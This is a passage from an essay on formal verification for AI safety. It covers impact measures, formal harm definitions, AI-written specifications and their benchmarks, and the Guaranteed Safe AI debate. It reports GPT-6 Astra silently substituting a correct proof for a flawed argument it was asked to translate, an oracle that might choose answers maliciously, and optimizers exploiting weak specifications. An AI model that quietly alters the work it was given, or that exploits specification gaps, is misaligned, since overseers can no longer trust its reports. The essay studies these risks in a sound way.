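Suppose the oracle is 99% sure about each of 1,000 other events and knows the rest for certain. The product is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the sneeze would barely affect a penalty based on the oracle's own probabilities.

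Another participant replied with a chain of events that an oracle could foresee, in which the question about the program amounts to a mathematical theorem that leads to new applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, because it would tell the researchers that the question was important. Christiano's own version avoided this by measuring effects for only an hour and, before anyone read the stored answer, destroying everything else in the box. That could help keep the oracle in its box for an hour, but it would not limit the answer's effects afterwards. He was also very sceptical that anyone could stop the oracle from choosing its answer maliciously.

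To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues compare the world after each action with the world in which the agent had done nothing at that one step. They also project both worlds forward to catch delayed effects. Under this rule, destroying Florida would incur an enormous penalty whatever the sneeze had done. In their simulations, this baseline combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided all the bad incentives they tested. They do not claim a complete solution, and their method assumes that the agent has an action equivalent to being switched off for one step and that somebody can describe every state of the environment. The energy technology would still count against an honest answer, so a heavy penalty could keep the oracle silent.

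Recent papers have found other gaps in impact measures. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that these measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they need observable states. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an AI assistant that steadily reduces a bystander's influence. Measures based on reachability show no change if every state remains reachable through somebody else's actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. For example, a robot that locks a man out of his house and keeps the key can still achieve as much as before, although the man can't.

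Overman and Bayati add that the original method has no principled way to choose the weight of the penalty and no guarantee about how often bad outcomes occur. Their replacement adjusts the weight after each observed result to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a target the user chooses. This guarantee covers only outcomes that somebody recognizes as bad, so it wouldn't cover a side effect that nobody noticed.

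*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for unrequested changes by language model agents at the evaluation stage. One method it cites replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them. Such tests can reveal a dangerous tendency, but they don't give a checker a property to verify.

Impact is also different from harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring change, not a standard for judging performance. A vaccine that ended malaria would have an enormous impact, while a small dose of poison in one person's tea would have very little.

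### Defining harm itself

In 2022 two groups proposed formal definitions of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson compare an action with a default action, such as giving no treatment. In a simplified form, the harm of an action that led to outcome y is

E[max(0, U(y*) − U(y))],

where U is the utility of an outcome and y* is what the default action would have produced in the same circumstances. The expectation covers whatever people remain unsure about once they have seen y. Because the formula counts only losses, a benefit to one patient can't cancel an injury to another.

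They illustrate the idea with two drugs for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both drugs give an 80% survival rate. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of surviving untreated, half of the people killed by drug B would otherwise have lived. Drug B therefore fatally harms 10% of all patients, while drug A harms nobody. A trial that recorded only who survived could not distinguish the drugs, however many patients it included.

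A simple comparison with the default fails when something else would have caused the same injury. If a poisoner kills someone whom a second poisoner was about to kill, the victim is no worse off than if the first had done nothing, but most people would still say that the first poisoner harmed them. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern base their definition of harm on a formal theory of causation that can handle such cases. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both some default level of well-being and the alternative outcome it is compared with.

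Either definition can serve as a property once people supply a causal model that covers actions nobody took, a utility function for everyone affected, and a default. Experiments can supply much of the causal model, though nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The default is partly a moral choice. A mediocre treatment may do no harm compared with no treatment, but considerable harm compared with the best care available.

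The definitions also cannot account for anything the model leaves out. If the chemical model in the pesticide example does not include bees, a compound that kills them can still count as harmless under either definition.

### Somebody else's database server

A participant in a 2024 forum debate about provably safe AI argued that this problem arises even when the surroundings consist entirely of software. A program can carry a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But suppose an old version of the database program MySQL, running on a server on the internet, has an unknown fault that a particular sequence of ordinary requests will trigger. The participant saw no way to prove that a new program will never send that sequence, because the proof checker doesn't have the code of every system the program might contact. The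 participant thought the problem would be far worse in biology, for example in a proof that a piece of synthetic DNA poses no indirect threat to human health.

We can make the argument more exact by writing E for the set of servers that the proof must cover. The harmlessness clause is then

∀e ∈ E: the program never triggers a fault in e.

If E contains every possible server, the clause is too strict. For any message, somebody could write a server that crashes on receiving it, so only a program that never sends anything would pass. If E contains only servers whose code people have described, the clause is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the MySQL server with the unknown fault. If E contains all servers that handle valid requests correctly, a program that sent only valid requests would pass, but the faulty server would again be outside E.

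If people have a particular server's exact code and enough computing power, they may still be able to prove that a program never triggers that server's faults. But they can't write a clause that protects every unknown server and still lets the program communicate.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has worked with Tegmark on provably safe systems, would put much of the burden of proof on the server's owner. In the debate he proposed building infrastructure with proofs that no adversary in a specified class can break it. If a server's owner has proved that no sequence of messages can crash it, senders don't need to prove that their messages won't. This is a good answer for new servers, but Omohundro acknowledged that older systems, which weren't designed for verification, would remain vulnerable during a difficult transition.

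### What the completeness theorem guarantees

Omohundro also claimed, more generally, that Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. If so, people who fail to find a proof of a true safety property only need to search harder, perhaps with an AI's help.

The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard logic for most formal mathematics. Let Γ be a set of axioms. If φ is true in every mathematical structure in which all of Γ is true, then somebody can derive φ from Γ:

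if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

The theorem guarantees a proof when φ follows from the axioms, but not whenever φ is true of the real system.

Suppose that Γ describes a new program and the rules of the network, but not the code of the MySQL server, and that φ is "the program never crashes the server". φ may be true because the real server handles the program's requests correctly. But Γ is also consistent with a server that crashes on the first request, which would make φ false, so no proof of φ from Γ exists. If people added a correct description of the real server to Γ, a proof may exist, but they would first have to know which servers to describe and what is in them.

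A complete description of a program doesn't guarantee a proof either. Imagine a program that works through every possible proof in ZF, the standard set theory in Alice's proposal, and deletes the user's files if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the program never deletes anything. But proving this would mean proving that ZF is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. People could prove the program harmless by adding an axiom that ZF is consistent, but they would then face the same difficulty with a program that searches for contradictions in the enlarged theory.

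Omohundro reasonably answers such examples by saying that people should design systems they can prove safe. Nobody needs a program that deletes files if mathematics is inconsistent. Careful design makes proofs easier to find, but it can't supply facts about a system's surroundings that the axioms leave out.

He also denied that he and Tegmark were promising a proof for any safety property a person might want. Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This property is much more manageable than "does no other harm" because it refers to pathogens that people have already identified. A synthesizer could satisfy it and still make a new pathogen.

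### Closed systems

The repair does work when a description covers everything that matters. Let V be the set of all variables in such a description, and M the set of those that an operation may change. "Nothing else changes" is then an exact property:

∀x ∈ V \ M: x after the operation = x before it.

People don't have to consider each x separately if V is complete. For example, a bank can require a payment program to change only the payer's and recipient's balances. If the bank has a million accounts, this clause protects the other 999,998 and any that customers open later. A second clause can require the total to stay the same.

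Dafny offers a similar guarantee for methods that run at the same time. If a method may neither read nor modify any existing object on the heap, it cannot disturb another method through shared memory. Programmers can rely on this without knowing what the other method does, because in the language's model the two can interact only through shared memory. A grid world is similarly closed. Its designers have defined every square and object, so a program can calculate exactly which states an action makes unreachable.

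People still have to keep such a system closed. For instance, the bank's proof assumes that no other program writes to its ledger, which engineers can enforce with access controls or separate hardware. But they can't control what happens after the payment. If the recipient spends the money on a weapon, the program has still changed only the two balances it was supposed to change.

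## Specifications written or translated by AI

AI systems can now write a program and the proof that it meets its specification, and researchers have begun to ask them for the specification as well. As proofs get easier to produce, wrong specifications account for more of the remaining risk. If 100 of 1,000 unverified programs violate their specifications and another 20 meet a specification that doesn't capture what the user wanted, proofs would expose the 100 but not the 20. If proofs then became so easy to produce that people used 10,000 verified programs, with specifications no better than before, 200 would be faulty, compared with 120 at the start.

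AI systems are finding more proofs. The top system on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public contest on hard Lean problems, has solved 264 of them. In an earlier copy of the page, the top system had solved 45, though the organizers have added problems since. A program checks every submitted solution, but new problem statements still need careful review.

### From a request to a proof

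In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the user might expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which drops every number that repeats. A typical language model writes a program for the first reading.

If the user also wants a proof, there are four steps between the wish and the verified program:

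1. The user puts the wish into words, and may leave something out or choose words with two readings.
2. An AI translates the words into a formal specification, a task known as autoformalisation. It may pick the wrong reading or make a slip in the logic.
3. An AI writes a program to meet the specification. Any passing program will do, including one with effects the user wouldn't want.
4. An AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker tests the proof.

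Only the fourth step has a mechanical check. Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches the user's intent.

Having one AI system do all the work also weakens the redundancy that Fonseca and colleagues credited for the clean record of verified code. When the same system writes the program and the specification, one misreading can cause the same mistake in both. For example, a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" may want every copy of a repeated item removed. A system that takes the phrase to mean keeping one copy will specify that, write a program that does it, and correctly prove that the program meets the specification.

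### Trivial, weak and impossible specifications

Suppose the user wants to remove every repeated number from the input list ℓ. Let r be the returned list and count(x, ℓ) the number of times x occurs in ℓ. Small logical errors can produce specifications that fail in very different ways.

For a list like [1,2,3,2,4], an AI might try to state that at least one number occurring once in the input survives, and write

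∃x: (count(x, ℓ) = 1 → x ∈ r).

This is trivially true. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so any number that isn't in ℓ works as x. Every list r therefore passes, including [99]. The AI should have written "and" (∧) instead of the arrow.

The condition

∀x: (x ∈ r → count(x, ℓ) = 1)

is too weak. It keeps repeated numbers out of the result but doesn't require any number to be in it, so the empty list passes, as it did in the sorting example. Experienced reviewers can miss this. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it had the same one-way arrow and the empty list satisfied it.

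With "and" where the arrow belongs, the condition becomes

∀x: (x ∈ r ∧ count(x, ℓ) = 1).

The result must now contain every whole number, which is impossible for a finite list, so no program can pass. This is more of a nuisance than a danger, because the user gets nothing. A contradiction among the assumptions is worse, because every program passes. For example, a specification might cover only inputs that are non-empty and have length zero, and no input meets both conditions.

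### Scoring a specification

Lahiri proposes to test a specification against known pairs of inputs and correct outputs, before anybody writes the program. A specification S is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried.

("Sound" here describes the specification, not a system of logic.) A specification that is too strict fails the first test, and one that is too weak does badly on the second.

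The same method works with altered programs. Take the condition that Lahiri offers to settle what the second user meant, which amounts to

∀x: (x ∈ r ↔ count(x, ℓ) = 1).

It accepts the correct result [1,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], so it is sound on that test. Here are ten altered programs and what they return for the same input:

| Altered program | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | [] | Rejected |
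| Returns the input unchanged | [1,2,3,2,4] | Rejected |
| Keeps one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | Rejected |
| Keeps only the repeated numbers | [2,2] | Rejected |
| Drops the first correct number | [3,4] | Rejected |
| Drops the last correct number | [1,3] | Rejected |
| Adds a zero at the end | [1,3,4,0] | Rejected |
| Reverses the correct list | [4,3,1] | Accepted |
| Returns each correct number twice | [1,1,3,3,4,4] | Accepted |
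| Returns the correct list and posts the input on a public website | [1,3,4] | Accepted |

The specification rejects seven of the ten, so its completeness score is 70%. The program that returns each number twice exposes a plain mistake in the specification, which a clause against repeats would fix. Accepting the reversed list may or may not be a mistake, because some users don't care about order. The last program passes for the same reason as the file-deleting sorter.

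With clauses for repeats and order, the score rises to 90%. But if the tester had not thought of the program that posts the input online, the improved specification would reject all nine remaining altered programs and score 100%. The score can therefore rise because the tester has overlooked something. Lahiri makes the related point that the alterations should resemble the mistakes people and AI systems really make. Testers who alter only the recorded outputs, as in Lahiri's own measure, can't include posting the input online at all.

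Even so, Lahiri and colleagues found real errors when they applied the measure to hand-labelled specifications. Three had the wrong label, and two were inconsistent because of copying mistakes.

When a user's meaning is unclear, somebody has to ask them. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep the repeated 2. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. TiCoder never asks about behavior that all its candidates share.

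### Success at proving and success at specifying

Many benchmarks for verified programming supply the formal specification, so they test only whether an AI can satisfy it, not whether it could have written it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, takes this approach with 2025 models. The best single model solved 89.2% of the 782 Dafny verification tasks, and 96.8% were solved by at least one model. The best model on the 4,006 Lean tasks solved 38.0%.

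Other benchmarks have the AI write both the specification and the proof but score them together. This is a poor test because a weaker specification makes the proof easier. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tests code, specifications and proofs both separately and in combination. To score a generated specification, an AI prover first tries to prove that it is sound and complete relative to a reference specification. The prover usually can't determine whether it is, and the specification is then scored using tests.

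*CLEVER* (2025), by Thakur and colleagues, sets a stricter test using 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification written in Lean by a person. The AI first writes its own specification without seeing the reference specification, then must prove the two equivalent. Next, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, with a ten-minute limit, the best systems passed the specification stage on 3 problems, the program stage on 14, and both on only 1.

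Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer AI systems on the same problems and concluded that much of the difficulty came from the benchmark. They found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The table separates specifying from proving. Its specification columns combine two runs of each system, while the program columns come from a single run.

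| System | Own specification judged valid (of 161) | Own specification proved equivalent to reference (of 161) | Program proved correct, sound entry (of 78) | Program proved correct, flawed entry (of 81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 70 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 72 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 53 | 24 |

(One of the 81 flawed entries had a sound reference but a faulty helper function, and the table leaves out two more entries that were infeasible for other reasons.)

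The last column shows an example of the specification gap. Claude wrote programs for 34 entries with flawed reference specifications and proved that the programs met those specifications. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, since a program can meet a specification that is too weak. Comparing specifications with each other exposed most of the flawed ones.

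Flawed references explain most of the wide difference between the first two columns. In 13 entries, however, the reference was sound and the AI had chosen another defensible reading of the English, most often about inputs at the edge of what the program should handle. CLEVER's rule counts such a specification as a failure. The rule can also accept a bad specification, because it requires a proof that any program that meets one specification on all inputs also meets the other. This is automatically true if no program can meet either, and Claude passed two flawed entries that way.

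"Judged valid" is a weaker verdict than "proved equivalent" because the AI systems made the judgements themselves. Sosso and colleagues inspected the strongest system's judgements and found them reliable.

The AI systems did better here than the people who wrote the references. Of the 80 flawed references, 48 had recurring slips in Lean notation. In 15 problems the author wrote "and" where "if … then" belonged, and in 12 Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the author intended. Claude's faulty specifications rarely had such slips. Most were missing a constraint, which is harder to spot because the rest of the formula is correct.

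### Mathematics as the clean case

A theorem has no side effects or physical surroundings, so in mathematics one can study in isolation whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

When an AI translates a problem into a formal statement, the statement can often be wrong. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) reports a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, on 823 problems from an analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle produced a Lean-checked proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements expressed the right theorem. So for at least 30% of the problems, it gave a valid proof of a different theorem. These figures are self-published and depend on the evaluator's own judgement of what each problem meant.

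In November 2025, Aristotle also produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) asked in a Lean community thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, whether the proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone got excited.

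The statement did match the one on the website. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had applied Aristotle to the problem, believed that it was a faithful translation of a slightly stronger version. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a sequence. Nobody noticed the omission until Aristotle solved the problem within hours. The reports that Aristotle settled a weaker problem than Erdős intended are therefore correct, but better autoformalisation would not have helped, because the error was in Erdős's own wording.

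Problem 728 shows how easily a formal statement can become trivial. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. (The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.) Without another condition, anybody could solve it by setting a = n and choosing a b between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Both products would then equal n!b!, so the first would divide the second. A useful statement has to exclude such solutions, for instance by requiring a and b to be at most a fixed fraction of n.

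A formal statement can also be correct and interesting but weaker than its title suggests. Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A Lean proof on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, disproves the conjecture by showing that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. According to its documentation, another formal problem about the same disproof requires a larger bound, with a fixed increase in the exponent of n. A headline could accurately describe either result as a disproof of the conjecture, but the second is stronger because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

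### When the proof and the paper differ

The argument people read may be wrong even when the formal statement is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks: translating a theorem's proof until Lean accepts the result, and translating a whole text faithfully. The AI succeeds at the first task if it finds any valid proof of the theorem.

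They illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it replaced the argument, without saying so, with one based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

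Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it uses m + 5, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments.

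Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code still shows that the main theorem is correct, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The difference between the code and the written proof is harmless for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who builds on the paper's m + 4 lemma would be relying on a statement that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish.

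The same paper argues that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. Such results rule out a method that works for every text, but a mathematician can still check a particular translation.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

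For those 42%, if the checker is correct, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the open problem named in the manuscript, and that the written argument matches the Lean proof closely enough for others to rely on its steps. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important.

For the other 58%, readers had only the manuscripts and whatever informal checks OpenAI had done. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes this to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in two others. A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed the error, because the faulty step would not have compiled. If the theorem was true, a less faithful translation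 might have corrected the step without any note of the change, as happened with the cubic.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with statements and hypotheses among the reasons for the revisions. Changing a hypothesis changes the theorem, so a Lean proof of the old version may not prove the new one.

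Expert attention is scarce at this scale. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs without Lean verification.

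### Checking the translation

One remedy is to have a second AI, which hasn't seen the request, translate the specification back into English. The impossible specification for removing duplicates would come back as "every whole number is in the result and occurs exactly once in the input", which is obviously wrong. The trivial one is harder to catch, because it would come back as "there is a number that, if it occurs once in the input, is in the result", and many readers would take that to mean what the user intended. The second AI might also translate a faulty specification into what the user probably meant, as GPT-6 Astra repaired the false proof.

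Translating a whole formal proof back into ordinary mathematics helps people understand it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) does this for the problem's AI-generated Lean proof to make it more accessible. But even a perfect translation won't cover websites if the specification doesn't.

A search for counterexamples is better at exposing weak conditions, because people quickly see that [1,1,3,3,4,4] is wrong even if they can't see what is wrong with a formula. Its success depends on the method. Sosso and colleagues cite a study that flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 specifications using property-based testing, which tries many automatically generated inputs and outputs. Their own audit found errors in 80.

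An AI prover can also check a specification with little effort by trying to prove that every output passes, that the empty list always passes, or that no output passes. Sosso and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, requiring at least one program that provably meets each specification, which would have excluded the two empty successes on CLEVER. These searches can find an output that nobody had imagined, but only within the terms of the specification, so a counterexample to a condition on lists is another list. Running the program on an isolated computer could reveal the public website, if the tester thinks to record network traffic.

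People can also have several AI systems write specifications independently and compare them. Each disagreement gives the user a specific question to answer, but there may be many. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 CLEVER problems, it produced 290 specifications, and only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because an effect that nobody thought of is missing from every version and comparing them won't reveal it. If two authors each have a 10% chance of missing an effect, and their oversights are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they learned from the same examples and tend to miss the same things, the figure can be as high as 10%. In the audit, some equivalence proofs on flawed entries succeeded because the AI had reproduced the reference's bug.

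Human review is slow and fallible. People wrote CLEVER's 80 flawed references, and experts approved the specification that an empty list satisfied. But a reviewer has much less to read when a proof is formal. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, whose ten results took up 249 pages. A reviewer who trusts Lean can skip the proofs and focus on the theorem statements and the definitions they use.

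Reviewers also know things that aren't in the specification. A reviewer might ask where else a program sends its input. Neither a formula about lists nor a search confined to them would lead to that question, so the reviewer has to think of it from experience, perhaps after seeing another program leak its users' data.

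## The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

A reviewer can read every clause in the specification of a small program. An AI system that runs a power grid or a laboratory would need a far longer specification and a description of everything the system affects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a general way to verify such systems.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that testing alone can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers can miss serious faults. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Proponents want developers to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, with a stated limit on how often a serious failure may happen.

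### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because people can't put a probability on everything. A model of a warehouse might give a forklift's brakes a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a shift, but allow for any route a worker could walk without assigning probabilities to the routes.

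The safety specification defines acceptable effects in terms of the world model's variables. If the model has no variable for noise, the specification can't limit noise.

The verifier takes the model, the specification and the AI's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. It then calculates a score for how well the policy meets the specification, or proves a limit on that score. In the paper's notation, the score is ψ(π, m), a number from 0 to 1, where π is the policy and m is the model. Suppose the score is the probability that the forklift hits nobody during a shift, and people require at least 0.9999. If the verifier proves that the score is between 0.99995 and 1, the policy may run. If it can prove only that the score is above 0.99, the policy may well be safe, but people shouldn't use it yet.

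The formal definition contains a small example of the problem it is meant to solve. A footnote allows verifiers that keep running and give increasingly accurate estimates, but the printed condition lets the range of possible values grow over time when it should shrink. Most readers will see the intended meaning, but a checker would apply the condition as written.

More importantly, the world model has to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification for a pesticide doesn't mention bees, a model without bees meets this requirement. The model can therefore meet all of the definition's accuracy requirements without closing the specification gap.

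The authors also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Somebody also has to supply ε, and its value is a claim about the real world that the verifier can't prove.

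### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if people managed to write it. The last column of this table applies their levels to a delivery drone.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The drone flies as its training taught it to |
| 1 | A panel of people judges safety | Observers rate its flights |
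| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Fly considerately" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Stay 30 metres from these mapped buildings |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognize some concepts | Stay 30 metres from anything a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | AI-written rules on noise, privacy and landing |
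| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Harm nobody, under a formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same specification would do for any machine |

Most of the verified software described so far has a level 3 specification. At level 4, the drone may still fly into a person whom the network misclassified as a bush, even if the proof is valid. Level 7 would close the specification gap by definition, but it requires an entire human morality, which Yudkowsky thought a safe wish would also need.

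*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that specifications get harder to write as an AI's work gets more open-ended, and that a strong optimizer can exploit small errors in them. One of its precautions is to rule out goals with no upper limit, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and gains nothing by optimizing further. This removes some of the incentive to exploit errors, but the incentive returns if people also ask for the cheapest policy that meets the specification.

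"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives similar scales for the other components. World models range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A program that sends messages could hardly meet that requirement, since some possible server would crash on receiving them. For the verifier, the paper calls for at least a known limit on how much the search has left uncovered, and preferably a proof.

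### Translating a password check

The first of the paper's eight examples is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the translation to match the original in the relevant program state and to avoid specified classes of security vulnerability. The world model consists of conditions on the inputs and a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do.

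Suppose the C program checks eight-letter passwords. The steps are then as follows:

1. People write the world model. Every password and every guess has eight lower-case letters, and an attacker can submit guesses and read the replies.
2. They write the specification. For every stored password p and guess g, new(p, g) = old(p, g), and the new program never reads memory outside p and g.
3. The AI supplies a Rust program with a proof.
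4. The verifier checks the proof, and people install the program only if it passes.

The C program compares all eight letters even after it finds a wrong one, so that every reply takes the same time. The AI's version stops at the first wrong letter. It gives the same answers and reads only permitted memory, so it passes. But an attacker who can time the replies precisely can work out the password one letter at a time. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, whereas trying every password could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

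People could prevent this by assuming in the threat model that the attacker can time replies, and by requiring equal reply times in the specification. The framework has an obvious place for both additions, and a security engineer would probably think of them, but the framework doesn't supply them. Requiring the translation to match the original also preserves the original's mistakes. If the C program accepts "aaaaaaaa" for every account, the translation has to accept it too.

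Some of the other examples are much more ambitious and would need specifications near the top of the scale. One is a household robot that must ensure no harm comes to people, and another is a "climate agent" that must stabilize the climate without damaging the ecosystem.

### Narrow and wide promises

The dispute is partly about whether the proposal should stand for narrow claims or very wide ones. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made both kinds in *Provably safe systems*. One narrow claim is that engineers could build a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials, a property they consider quite easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues cite them and add the example of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

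Tegmark and Omohundro make their broadest claims when discussing terrorists who use AI to develop a biological weapon. They write that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. For instance, an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". They also suggest that anyone who wants an AI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

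The difference is clear if we write the claims as properties. Let B be a list of known pathogens. The narrow property is

∀x: (the machine makes x → x ∉ B),

and the wide one is

∀x: (the machine makes x → x is safe for humans).

Experts can write out B, so the first property is an ordinary specification at level 3, though it doesn't cover new pathogens. The second property has no agreed formal definition, and no existing model of the human body could establish it, so here the specification gap is an objection to the claim itself.

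Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer, objected in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formally checking whether DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment beneath *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a check. They assumed that a body such as a safety board had approved a list of DNA sequences, and that the machine making the DNA would make only sequences on that list.

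Allowing only what a board has approved is a much better specification than a list of banned pathogens, because it blocks everything nobody has reviewed. It also makes safety depend on the board's judgement. The proof establishes only that the machine follows the list, so if the board approves something harmful, the machine will make it. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new. Omohundro's clarification answers Hatfield-Dodds on the synthesizer, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier sentence about a design AI, whose purpose is to design things that aren't on any list yet.

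Even the property about credentials is narrower than it sounds, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. A proof about software also doesn't cover physical tampering with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the hardware to carry proofs as well.

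### Dickson's five limitations

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both papers. He predicted five limitations:

1. People will get proofs about rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods, but no strong guarantees about the world itself.
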